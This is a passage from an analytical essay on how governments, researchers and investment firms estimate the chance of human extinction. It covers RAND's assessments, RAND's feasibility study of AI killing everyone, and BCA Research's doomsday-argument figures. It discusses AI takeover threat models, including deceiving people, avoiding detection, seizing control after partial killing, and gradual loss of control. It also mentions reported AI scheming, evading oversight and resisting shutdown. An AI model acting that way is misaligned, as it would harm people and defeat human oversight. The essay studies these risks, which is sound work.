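In a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", Willis and colleagues first cite the lack of evidence. AI is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could cause extreme climate change. The team would therefore have low confidence in a probability from any source "for the foreseeable future".

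This is a better reason to publish a wide range with a warning than to publish no estimate of likelihood. The team also did not apply the same standard to consequences. It estimated that a supereruption's effects on the climate would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, and rated its confidence in that estimate "low". It explained that most of the available numbers are speculative, such as one from a news website quoting a scientist. If such a weak estimate of deaths can help planners, an equally weak estimate of likelihood could help them too.

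This objection treats a probability as a fact about the world, like the half-life of an isotope. Willis and colleagues write that experts can suggest how likely a nuclear war is, but that the true probability is not knowable. If a probability is instead a statement of how confident a well-informed person should be, nobody has to discover its true value before using it. The team also confusingly applies "epistemic" to uncertainty about things that are unknown and unknowable, whereas most risk analysts use it for uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce.

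The team also doubts that structured elicitation would work for very new or poorly understood risks, but it did not try the method. Congress had asked for expert estimates, which suggests that legislators already knew there was no frequency data to use. The doubt seems excessive for infectious disease, because epidemiologists have seen many outbreaks. Good questioning can also expose careless answers, as Manheim found when he pressed experts about a disease that kills a billion people.

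The doubt is much better founded for AI, because experts have never observed a takeover by an advanced AI system that they could learn from. A careful procedure could remove inconsistencies like those in the AI Impacts survey, but it couldn't show that the remaining answers were accurate.

The last reason is that the six hazards come from very different processes, and the evidence for each is of a different kind. This makes them hard to rank by the common method of multiplying probability by consequences. Willis and colleagues think a ranking by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They prefer to describe how each hazard could unfold, whom it would harm and where someone could intervene.

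Analysts can compare the chance of extinction from different hazards because the outcome is the same whether an asteroid or an AI system causes it. But if a table put 5% for AI next to 0.0003% for asteroids, many readers would conclude that AI is about 17,000 times as dangerous. They might never learn that one number came from a questionnaire and the other from counting asteroids. Analysts can report the quality of the evidence next to each number. The RAND team does something close to this in a chart that places all the hazards on one scale for evidence and another for geographic reach.

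The descriptive approach is useful to emergency planners, who learn more from the sequence "ash, crop failure, famine" than from an annual rate of 0.0067%. But to decide how much to spend, a government also needs to judge how likely the sequence is.

### The probability implied by a budget

A spending decision gives away something about that judgement. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of human extinction over the next 30 years by a tenth. Suppose also that the government values preventing one death at $10 million and counts only the 340 million people now living in the United States. Their deaths then represent a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If P is the chance of extinction without the programme, the money is well spent when

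0.1 × P × $3,400,000 billion > $1 billion,

which means when P is more than about 3 in a million. That happens to be the 30-year chance of a 3 km asteroid impact.

A government that believes these figures acts as though the probability is above 3 in a million if it approves the programme and below that if it rejects it. The budget therefore gives only a lower or upper bound on the probability. It is also poor evidence of what officials believe, because they could reject the programme for political reasons or because they doubt that the money would cut the risk by a tenth. But the example does show that a funding decision still implies a judgement about the probability when a report leaves it out. Willis and colleagues would reply that governments should choose measures that work acceptably across many scenarios, which is a serious alternative but still requires someone to decide which scenarios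 deserve money.

### After the assessment

The law gave the department until 23 December 2023 to report to Congress. RAND announced the finished assessment about ten months later, on 31 October 2024, in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The department published the assessment with a disclaimer that the results do not necessarily reflect official opinion or policy.

The assessment was supposed to be the first step. Congress also told the department to add an annex to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if several levels of critical infrastructure are out of action for a long time. According to a note in the U.S. Code, FEMA has a year after the annex is added to test the strategy in an exercise, and the department must send Congress recommendations for putting it into practice.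 These measures would greatly help the survivors of a global catastrophe but would be useless after extinction.

Neither FEMA nor the department appears to have published such an annex, and the time limit for the exercise does not start until there is one. The Congressional Research Service reports that President Trump set up a council in January 2025 for a "full-scale review" of FEMA, and dismissed every member of the agency's existing advisory council at about the same time. The review council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. This upheaval may have delayed the work on catastrophes, but that is a guess. The next assessment is due by the end of 2033.

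AI would be hard to cover in the annex in any case. For each of the other hazards, Willis and colleagues list ways to improve response and recovery, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war or coordinating warnings for a supereruption. For AI they write that this is "not applicable", because it is so uncertain how a disaster would happen and what would result. They do recommend prevention, including safer systems, human oversight of high-risk decisions and possibly a pause in development. But uncertainty about how a disaster would start is a weak reason not to prepare for its effects. If an AI-assisted attack shut down the power grid, people would need the same food and water as after any other blackout.

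### The UK's bands

The British government is more willing to give probabilities for disasters. In the *National Risk Register* (2025), the Cabinet Office describes a reasonable worst case for each risk and assigns it to one of five likelihood bands, ranging from below 0.2% to above 25%. The likelihoods cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for deliberate attacks.

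An extinction estimate would fit on that scale. Stern's 0.1% a year comes to 0.5% over five years, in the second-lowest band. Hubinger's 10% in a decade, if the risk is spread evenly, comes to just over 5% over five years, in the second-highest band.

The impact scale does not separate extinction from much smaller disasters. Its top band, "catastrophic", begins at just over 1,000 deaths in the UK and has no upper limit, so a severe pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands of people would get the same rating as the death of everyone in the country. The method also excludes extinction before impact is rated, because a reasonable worst case leaves out the most extreme versions of an event. This makes sense for a document that helps emergency services prepare, since they cannot plan a response to an event that nobody survives. The absence of extinction from the register is therefore not evidence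 that British officials consider it impossible.

The government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure that can make other dangers worse, and does not score such risks in the same way. Like RAND's similar view of AI as an amplifier, this approach produces no probability.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official scientific assessment of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, which involved more than 100 experts and was backed by over 30 countries. The report discusses the possibility that people lose control of AI systems but gives no probability for it. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely this is.

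That is accurate but of little use to a minister. Wide disagreement might mean a range from one in a million to one in a thousand, or from 1% to 90%, and those would justify very different policies. Bengio's group could have published the range without endorsing any number in it, as the RAND team did for nuclear war. Its reluctance is understandable, since many governments have a stake in the text and newspapers would probably have quoted only the highest figure.

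### Andrew Leigh's one in six

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, gave an estimate in a lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, published on a government website as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He defined extinction as the complete loss of our species and, citing Ord, put the odds "of such a catastrophe" over the coming century at one in six.

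Leigh, like Oxera, used Ord's figure for existential catastrophe as the probability of extinction alone, which should be lower. The Treasury has not calculated the figure itself, so the figure's appearance on a government website adds no evidence for it.

Most of the lecture's argument does not depend on that number. Leigh multiplies the welfare of each future year by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. If the extinction rate is constant, this has the same effect as Stern's discounting. A recession lowers welfare for a few years, whereas extinction reduces it to zero in every later year. Leigh concludes that even a small probability of extinction deserves attention.

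Leigh also cites a model by the economist Charles Jones. Under some assumptions in the model, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's baseline case, the justified spending is above 8% of GDP. These results depend on the chance of catastrophe and on how much spending can reduce it, but they do not require a chance close to one in six.

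Leigh accepts that nobody can calculate the probabilities as an actuary would, but he argues that abandoning cost–benefit analysis for that reason would deprive governments of "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". This is a better answer than RAND's silence, provided that the analysis tests a range of probabilities and shows where the decision changes, instead of relying on a single borrowed figure attached to the wrong outcome.

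## RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025 and written by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether it is physically possible for an AI system to kill every human being if it set out to do so. The report does not address how likely anyone is to build such a system, or whether the system would try. It is a feasibility analysis, in which the analyst looks for a series of steps that would produce an outcome, then checks whether anything known makes one of them impossible.

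Lathrop and Moon had also worked on RAND's 2024 assessment for Congress, which gave no figure for AI. Asking whether AI could kill everyone appeals to people who distrust probabilities, because the obstacles depend partly on physics and geography, which researchers can check.

### The hypothesis and the three means

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for an AI to wipe out, whatever tools it had. A scenario would count against the hypothesis only if every human died, not if civilisation collapsed and some people survived.

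A single sound scenario would refute this hypothesis, but the team could not prove it by ruling scenarios out, since there may always be another they did not think of. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A scenario with a one in five chance of working would be an enormous danger, but it would not refute the hypothesis, because nobody could show for certain that it would work.

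The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet.

| Means | Main obstacle to killing everyone | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Too few weapons for so many scattered people | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would avoid infection | Not ruled out |
| Geoengineering | Someone would have to hide a vast industrial effort | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

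For nuclear war, Vermeer's team imagined an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The team expected survivors for much the same reasons as the 2024 assessment, including the limits on soot and fallout. Vermeer writes that such a war would "most likely" fall short of extinction, which doesn't quite rule it out.

The team was less reassuring about disease. It judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread it. But some communities would cut themselves off once they understood the danger. To reach them, the AI would need human helpers or capable robots while the power and maintenance it relied on were breaking down. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as concluding that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

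Ordinary climate change, even if it sped up, would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but say it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about. Their hypothesis was about AI, so this neither refuted nor confirmed it.

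### Survivor arithmetic

The team is sceptical largely because a catastrophe could kill almost everyone and still be far from causing extinction. If a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, 820,000 would still be alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The death rate would have to be about 99.99995% to leave only 4,000.

These percentages apply to the whole population, including people the disease never reaches. If it killed everyone who caught it but 1% never caught it, 82 million people would survive. This is why the team focused so much on isolated communities. It is also why the analysis found geoengineering a greater extinction threat than nuclear weapons, since hot air would surround every refuge and isolation would give no protection.

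Humanity's recovery would also depend on how the survivors were spread out and whether they could grow food. If 820,000 people lived close together with working farms, they would have a good chance of recovering, but the same number scattered across the world in groups of twenty might not. RAND accepts that survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the species could still be in serious danger even if enough people lived to revive it.

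For example, suppose a nuclear war is certain to leave survivors, but the damage gives them a one in ten chance of dying out over the next two centuries. Any long-run estimate of extinction should then include a tenth of the probability of that war.

### The four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
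- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception in AI.

In September 2026 Axios reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to improve at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios added that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Surviving without people looks like the hardest requirement for AI to meet, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. Robots could eventually do that work. Another RAND paper,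 on robotics and advanced AI, raises the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI systems.

The four capabilities on the list probably aren't independent, because the same advances in planning and general ability could help with several of them. This matters when estimating the chance that some future system will have all four. If each had a 50% chance of appearing and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If they always came together or not at all, it would be 50%. An AI with all four might still fail to kill everyone.

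The objective is the most doubtful item on the list. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI catastrophe does not require hostility, because a system might seek resources or continued operation simply to complete some other task. RAND's requirement covers an AI that plans to kill everyone as a step towards another goal, but not one that causes extinction as a side effect.

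RAND excludes this possibility on the grounds that nobody could carry out geoengineering on that scale unintentionally, because it would involve hiding the work from human observers. This argument holds only while the observers can stop what they see. If AI systems ran much of the world's industry and people could no longer overrule them, the systems could ruin the climate openly, for reasons unrelated to killing anyone.

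### What feasibility says about probability

For any one route to extinction that depends on a deliberate attempt,

P(extinction by this route) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

If a route to extinction is physically impossible, the probability of extinction by that route is zero, however many malicious AI systems there are. If the route is possible, an attempt has some chance of succeeding, but that chance could be one in a billion or close to 1. The study also doesn't estimate how likely an attempt is. A reader could therefore accept all its findings about pathogens and put the probability of extinction by that route at 0.0001% or at 50%.

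Nobody should be completely certain that a given way of causing extinction is impossible, but a feasibility study can still give an upper limit on its probability. Suppose a reader is 98% sure that no nuclear war could kill everyone, and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes an all-out nuclear war this century. If these two judgements are independent, the chance that AI causes human extinction through nuclear war this century is at most 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%.

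The same reasoning can show that a forecast is too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the nuclear experts' answers imply that about 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' answers imply about 2%. RAND's physical argument is a good reason to prefer the superforecasters' figure, or a lower one.

Ruling out one way AI could cause extinction lowers the total probability less than ruling out a natural hazard does. If a forecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 10% and attributes 2 percentage points of that to nuclear war, finding that nuclear war could not kill everyone would not necessarily lower the total to 8%, because a capable AI that wanted everyone dead would choose another method. Asteroids and other natural hazards don't adapt like this, which is one reason their probabilities are easier to add up than those of an intelligent adversary's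 plans.

Published accounts of the study often treat difficulty as if it were likelihood. Vermeer writes that killing everyone would be "very hard", and The Sociable summarizes the findings by saying AI is "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own. But how hard something is depends on who is trying. The United States landed people on the Moon six times in less than four years, even though doing so was immensely hard.

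### What the study leaves out

In a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the study judges each method by whether it could kill everyone by itself. The RAND report concedes that a capable adversary might realistically use several methods together.

It is hard to say how much a combination of methods would add. A remote island that escaped one disaster would probably be well placed to escape another, so many more people would survive both than if survival were random. If it were random, two methods that each spared one person in 10,000 would leave only about 80 people alive. A combination becomes much more dangerous if the adversary uses one method to attack the survivors of another. The RAND team mentions this possibility but analyses it in less depth than the separate methods.

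The Observatory's more serious objection is that an AI could take control after killing only a small share of people, then take as long as it liked to cause extinction, by any means. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population.

The comparison with Rotterdam is rather loose, because a German army had already invaded and the figure counts only the deaths from one bombing. But taking control of a population does require far fewer deaths than exterminating it. Once in control, an AI would have less need to hide or to persuade anyone, so it may not have to meet all four of RAND's requirements.

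Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could lose control to AI systems gradually, without force, by handing them more and more important decisions until people depend on them and have no realistic way to take the decisions back. They treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction, because people might live on in material comfort. By that definition, RAND could justifiably leave out disempowerment as an outcome. Leaving out loss of control as a route to extinction is harder to justify, although a critic who relies on this route still has to explain why the AI would then kill everyone. In a separate RAND publication, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider how governments and developers should prepare for loss of control.

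The Observatory also complains that the study gives no reason why a future AI would use only these three means. Something much more intelligent than the researchers might invent a weapon they could not imagine. Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use new technology such as nanotechnology, but his team tested only familiar threats. One reader replied that critics should offer a concrete strategy RAND had missed. That is a reasonable request, but RAND's list could be incomplete even if no critic can name such a strategy.

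*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a broader set of scenarios, as possibilities to avoid rather than forecasts. Its definition of omnicide covers the death of "all or almost all humans", so it includes outcomes that would fail RAND's test. A disaster with 800,000 survivors would probably count as omnicide under this definition, but it would not be extinction.

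There is a good case for RAND's narrow scope, because nobody can check the physical limits of an unknown weapon, and an analysis that allowed any imaginable technology could never rule out a route to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki, who also decline to estimate a probability, argue that evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to show that it could cause extinction, since an argument for extinction also has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

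Restricting the study to known technology also strengthens its alarming findings. If existing technology could make the planet uninhabitable, new inventions can only add to the dangers. The restriction doesn't strengthen the reassuring finding about nuclear weapons, which applies only to the arsenals the team examined and not to weapons yet to be invented.

The Observatory found the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article about it. According to its reply, the report treats two ways AI might cause nuclear war as serious risks: deceiving people with authority over the weapons, and taking control of nuclear systems without permission. These could kill billions of people, and the final answer excludes them only because the question was about killing everyone.

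### Vermeer on forecasts and policy

Vermeer writes that forecasters often give a 0% to 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and that his team doubted such predictions were useful for making policy or reducing risk. The range has since become much wider. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent statements by AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which implies a hazard rate of 40% a year.

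Such a wide range supports Vermeer's doubts about the forecasts, but his study cannot narrow it much. Finding a possible route to extinction contradicts only someone who thinks extinction is strictly impossible, and hardly any forecaster does. RAND's findings are equally compatible with a probability of one in a million and with Williams's 70%.

Vermeer's main policy conclusion depends on the size of a risk that the study deliberately did not estimate. He opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". Someone who believed Williams's figure could accept the study's physics and still want to stop AI development.

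*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion and calls for a coordinated worldwide halt. It cites probabilities including 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Bengio's figure was for AI turning out "catastrophic" and Amodei's was for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation, so neither is an estimate of the probability of extinction.

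Vermeer's practical recommendations have a firmer basis. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. Restricting the gases would make a necessary step harder in one of the routes to extinction that the team did not rule out, however likely anyone is to attempt it. The team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction, so reducing their number is an odd way to lower that risk, but it makes more sense if a war could leave survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster.

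The Observatory calls the RAND team's approach "wait and see", which is a little unfair because Vermeer recommends acting now on pathogens, gases and weapons. But apart from safety research, nothing he recommends would stop developers from building an AI with the four capabilities his team identified.

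## Investment research and banks

RAND's researchers worked out what an AI would need to kill everyone, but did not estimate how likely that was. BCA Research, a firm that sells economic analysis to investors, has published several probabilities for the end of humanity since 2016, mostly with very little explanation. No bank appears to have published an extinction probability of its own, although one may have done so in research that only clients can read.

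### BCA Research's estimates

BCA Research's estimates of the chance of human extinction come from its chief strategist, Peter Berezin. In 2016 the firm called the annihilation of all human life "the mother of all tail risks" (a tail risk is an unlikely event with extreme consequences) and put the chance of it at 50% by 2290 and 95% by 2710. Berezin's *Life, Death, And Finance In The Cosmic Multiverse* (2021) gave a median extinction date of 2790. The public summary of BCA's *ChatGPT And The Curse Of The Second Law* (May 2023) puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by the middle of the century at more than 50%.

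| Year | Claim | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% chance of extinction by 2290 | 0.25% |
| 2016 | 95% chance of extinction by 2710 | 0.43% |
| 2021 | 50% chance of "doomsday" by 2790 | 0.09% |
| 2022 | 10% chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within 12 months | 10% |
| 2023 | More than 50% chance of extinction from AI by mid-century | At least 2.5% |

The 2023 claim implies an annual rate at least ten times that of the 2016 median and more than double that of Evan Hubinger's statement. A constant 2.5% a year would give a 22% chance of extinction over Hubinger's ten years, compared with his "more than 10%".

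The 2022 figure is for a nuclear war that ends civilisation, which many people could survive, so it is not an estimate of the probability of extinction. It comes from BCA Research's *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, published soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Business Insider quotes the firm as saying that it assigned the 10% "subjectively" and that any such estimate has "a huge margin of error". IO&C's *Why investors should stop worrying (and learn to love the bomb)* criticised BCA for giving little detail about its method, and pointed out that much of the world would probably stay habitable after such a war. The year passed without a nuclear war, as it should nine times out of ten if the forecast was right.

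BCA's public summaries don't explain the 2016 or 2023 figures either. The public summary of its latest report, *Boom Before Doom* (May 2026), gives no probability. In it, Berezin claims that being alive "at the dawn of the AI age" is a hint that AI will lead to humanity's demise. He also claims that quantum mechanics offers some comfort, because you will be conscious only in timelines where the world survives. The 2021 report, which is publicly available in full, sets out the reasoning that seems to lie behind both claims.

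### The doomsday argument

The first claim looks like a version of the doomsday argument, which treats your place in history as evidence about how long humanity will last. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* traces the argument to a 1983 lecture by the physicist Brandon Carter and a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie.

Berezin introduces the argument with two urns that look the same from outside. One contains balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You pick an urn at random and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn, so the probability that you have the ten-ball urn rises from 50% to 99.999%.

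In the next step of the argument, people replace the balls. Berezin puts the number of humans born so far at about 100 billion, and Scientific American puts it at 117 billion. Suppose the total number of people who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 quadrillion. If you are a random draw from that total, you are a million times more likely to be roughly the 100 billionth person born if the total is 200 billion. Someone who initially thought the two totals equally likely should therefore be 99.9999% sure of the smaller one, and so of a shorter future for humanity.

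Most people would not limit themselves to two possibilities. A more general version imagines everyone who will ever be born standing in a line, in order of birth, with you equally likely to be at any point in it. The chance that you are in the first half is 50%, the chance that you are in the first twentieth is 5%, and so on. This gives

P(total births > k × births so far) = 1/k

for any k of at least 1. There is a 50% chance that the total will be more than 200 billion and a 5% chance that it will be more than 2 trillion. (Strictly, this also assumes that you had no other information about how long humanity would last.)

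To turn births into dates, Berezin assumes that women will have two children each on average, which keeps the number of births per year steady. The total number of people ever born then doubles by 2790, his median date for doomsday. This implies 130 million births a year, close to the present number. At that rate, however, the 95% point is about 14,600 years away, far later than the date of 2710 that BCA gave in 2016.

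The 2016 figures do fit the doomsday argument if the population keeps growing. If births start at 130 million in 2016 and rise by 0.65% a year, the formula gives a 49.7% chance of doomsday by 2290 and a 94.7% chance by 2710, which round to BCA's numbers. BCA's summary does not mention this method, but BCA probably used something like it, because a single growth rate reproduces both figures.

If so, the 2016 estimate contains no information about asteroids, weapons or AI. It also assumes that births will rise to nearly 12 billion a year by 2710, which is more than the number of people now alive. Because the argument counts births, a larger population reaches the expected total sooner. A lower forecast of births would explain why the median moved 500 years later between 2016 and 2021, even if Berezin did not think the world had become safer.

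### From 1% to more than 50%

The doomsday argument alone can't produce BCA's 2023 claim. At 130 million births a year, about 3.5 billion people would be born between 2023 and 2050, so the formula gives only a 3.4% chance that humanity ends by then. The extra risk has to come from a separate judgement about AI. Berezin wrote in 2021 that the true date might be much earlier than 2790, because superintelligent AI probably makes the present an exceptionally dangerous time.

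That judgement could be quite mild, because the doomsday argument multiplies whatever risk you start with. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050. About 104 billion people will ever have lived if it does, compared with 10 trillion if it doesn't. Being born as early as you were is therefore about 96 times more likely if AI kills everyone. This raises the odds of extinction from 1:99 to roughly 96:99, and the probability from 1% to 49%.

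The result depends heavily on how many people you expect to live if things go well:

| Total births if humanity survives | Chance of extinction by 2050, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 9% |
| 10 trillion | 49% |
| 100 trillion | 91% |

BCA has not said publicly that it reached "more than 50%" in this way. But anyone who accepts the doomsday argument and thinks humanity could have a huge future will get a high figure from almost any starting point. Two people could agree about the dangers of AI and still estimate the probability of extinction at 9% and 91%, because one of them expects humanity to settle other planets if it survives.

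### Objections

One problem is that the estimate depends on who is counted, and the argument doesn't settle who should be. Berezin counts every human birth, but the argument could just as well cover only people able to understand it, or every conscious being, including our evolutionary ancestors and any conscious machines. If the count were 10 billion so far and grew by 130 million a year, the median end date would be 77 years away. If it were 200 billion and grew at the same rate, the median end date would be more than 1,500 years away.

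The group could also end without humanity dying out. This would happen if our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as human, or if people stopped being able to follow the argument. A long decline in population would also fit the argument's prediction. If the world settled at a billion people living 80 years each, there would be 12.5 million births a year, and another 100 billion births would take 8,000 years. So even if the doomsday argument is correct, an investor can't conclude from it that AI will cause human extinction. Berezin's phrase "the dawn of the AI age" implies that cause without giving any evidence for it.

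Another objection is to the starting odds rather than to the line of people. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that many people exist, because more people means more chances for one of them to be you. If the choice is between 200 billion and 200 quadrillion births, your existence favours the larger total by a million to one. Your early birth number then favours the smaller total by the same factor, which returns the odds to exactly 50–50.

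The self-indication assumption would defeat the doomsday argument, but it isn't clearly true and has strange consequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines physicists choosing between two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times more observers. Under the assumption, they should be almost certain of that theory without running an experiment. Many philosophers find this at least as hard to accept as the doomsday argument.

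Some versions of the argument are meant to avoid the objection. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) reworks it so that the answer is the same with or without the self-indication assumption, and estimates a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2% a year for the coming century. This is close to BCA's 0.25% from the same year, but the agreement adds little because both estimates start from birth order and so are not independent.

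In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Mogensen says he believes the original doomsday argument has a "crucial flaw" and proposes a related argument that avoids it. The new version uses importance instead of birth order. People alive today seem unusually important because they may decide whether humanity survives. It would be an astonishing coincidence for us to be among the most important people ever if trillions are still to come, but much less surprising if there are few people after us. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives the underlying principle that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it less surprising.

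Mogensen's argument is closer than Carter's to Berezin's remark about the dawn of the AI age. But Mogensen allows that, instead of accepting the conclusion, we could become much less confident that people today have such influence over the long-run future. Someone who thinks the importance of the present AI boom is exaggerated can therefore accept the reasoning but reject the conclusion. The argument also gives no annual rate of extinction unless someone first puts numbers on the importance of people today and the size of the future.

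The doomsday argument is a poor basis for a published probability, although it is harder to refute than it looks and reasonable to take seriously. In Berezin's example, the chance of a short future is either 50% or 99.9999%, depending on an assumption that philosophers have not settled and that no fact about AI could settle.

### The timelines that survive

The second claim in *Boom Before Doom* relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Physicists disagree about whether these branches exist. If they do, and AI kills everyone in some of them, the only people left to observe the outcome will be in the branches where humanity survived. In 2021 Berezin called this "collective subjective immortality".

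Nobody will ever observe their own extinction, but this has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Everyone alive in 2050 will find that humanity survived, whether the chance of survival until then was 99% or 1%. Because this is true in both cases, it can't help anyone decide between them.

Berezin illustrates the mistake himself. A man called Bill buys a lottery ticket and arranges for a friend to shoot him in his sleep unless he wins. If the plan works, Bill is certain to be rich if he wakes up, but he is no more likely to win. The plan only removes the versions of Bill who would have woken up poor, and Berezin calls it "a really bad idea". Likewise, survival is certain for those who survive, but if the chance of extinction is 50%, everybody still dies in half of the branches, measured by weight.

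BCA wrote in its 2023 summary that "everyone who reads this report will likely live well beyond 100", apparently because it thinks an AI that doesn't kill us will cure most diseases. But a reader who was 40 in 2023 won't turn 100 until 2083, and BCA estimates a better than even chance that AI will kill that reader by about 2050. The prediction is therefore believable only for readers who survive.

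The branches also would not necessarily spare anyone the experience of a catastrophe. Death from an engineered disease could take days. Berezin accepts that a patient dying of an ordinary illness should expect to get steadily sicker before any miraculous recovery. He also notes that someone who lives through a plane crash is more likely to wake up in agony than unharmed. A person who relied on quantum mechanics for protection might be one of a few injured survivors.

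Berezin's talk *AI Risks and Opportunities* covers how "cosmic selection bias", the fact that only survivors can look back, may blind us to the dangers of AI. This bias is a good reason not to treat the absence of past disasters as proof of safety, but it does not provide a probability of extinction.

Past survival is still some evidence about the risk, as Berezin showed with the Cold War. If the chance of all-out nuclear war had been 10% in every year from 1950 to 1990, only 1.5% of worlds would have survived all forty years. Across all worlds, far more people would then have been alive in 1950 than in 2021. Finding yourself in 2021 is therefore evidence that the danger was much lower than 10% a year. About three months after he published this, BCA put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next twelve months at 10%. The invasion of Ukraine could have made that year much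 more dangerous than an average Cold War year, but BCA might have explained more fully why a rate it had just called implausible for the Cold War now applied.

The forum essay *Quantum Immortality* raises the possibility that people who believe in quantum immortality can't estimate probabilities properly, at least when they ask what is likely to save them from AI. That may be too pessimistic, because they can estimate the chance of survival in the ordinary way if they don't count their own future experience as a reason to raise it.

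### Why investors can ignore the number

A forecast that AI will probably kill everyone is consistent with advice to buy shares, and showing this doesn't require quantum mechanics. Suppose $100 in shares will be worth $110 next year if humanity survives, $100 in bonds will be worth $104, and both will be worth nothing if everyone is dead. With a 50% chance of extinction, the expected values are $55 for shares and $52 for bonds. With a 1% chance, they are $108.90 and $102.96. In both cases, the expected value of the shares is about 6% higher.

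In a 2022 note on nuclear war, BCA argued that the contents of your portfolio no longer matter if a missile is on its way, so "from a purely financial perspective, you should largely ignore existential risk". That is right as advice on choosing between shares and bonds, but it means the advice doesn't test the probability. A client who believed BCA's 50% and one who thought it ridiculous could hold the same investments and earn the same return, so an error in the figure would cost neither of them money.

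This reasoning does not hold if a catastrophe leaves survivors. An owner of farmland would be much better off after a nuclear war than an owner of technology shares, so someone who fears collapse more than extinction has a reason to invest differently. BCA also warned that fear of war could cause a market panic like the one early in the pandemic. A high chance of extinction is also a reason to save less and spend more now, so some economists look for signs of it in interest rates.

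Investors seem to think about AI doom mainly in terms of how it would affect share prices, assuming the world carries on. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports one argument that a serious threat makes AI spending a necessity rather than a luxury for companies and governments, which would be good for AI firms. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that others feared the White House would respond to the warnings by taking a stake in a company, diluting existing shareholders. Either group could be right about prices without having a view on extinction.

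Even BCA does not always give a probability. Its June 2025 report *What Happens If AI Can Do Everything Better Than Humans?* predicts that real incomes will rise "provided that humanity can overcome the existential risks posed by AI". This forecast is conditional, so it does not require an estimate of how likely humanity is to overcome those risks.

### The Dallas Fed's extinction line

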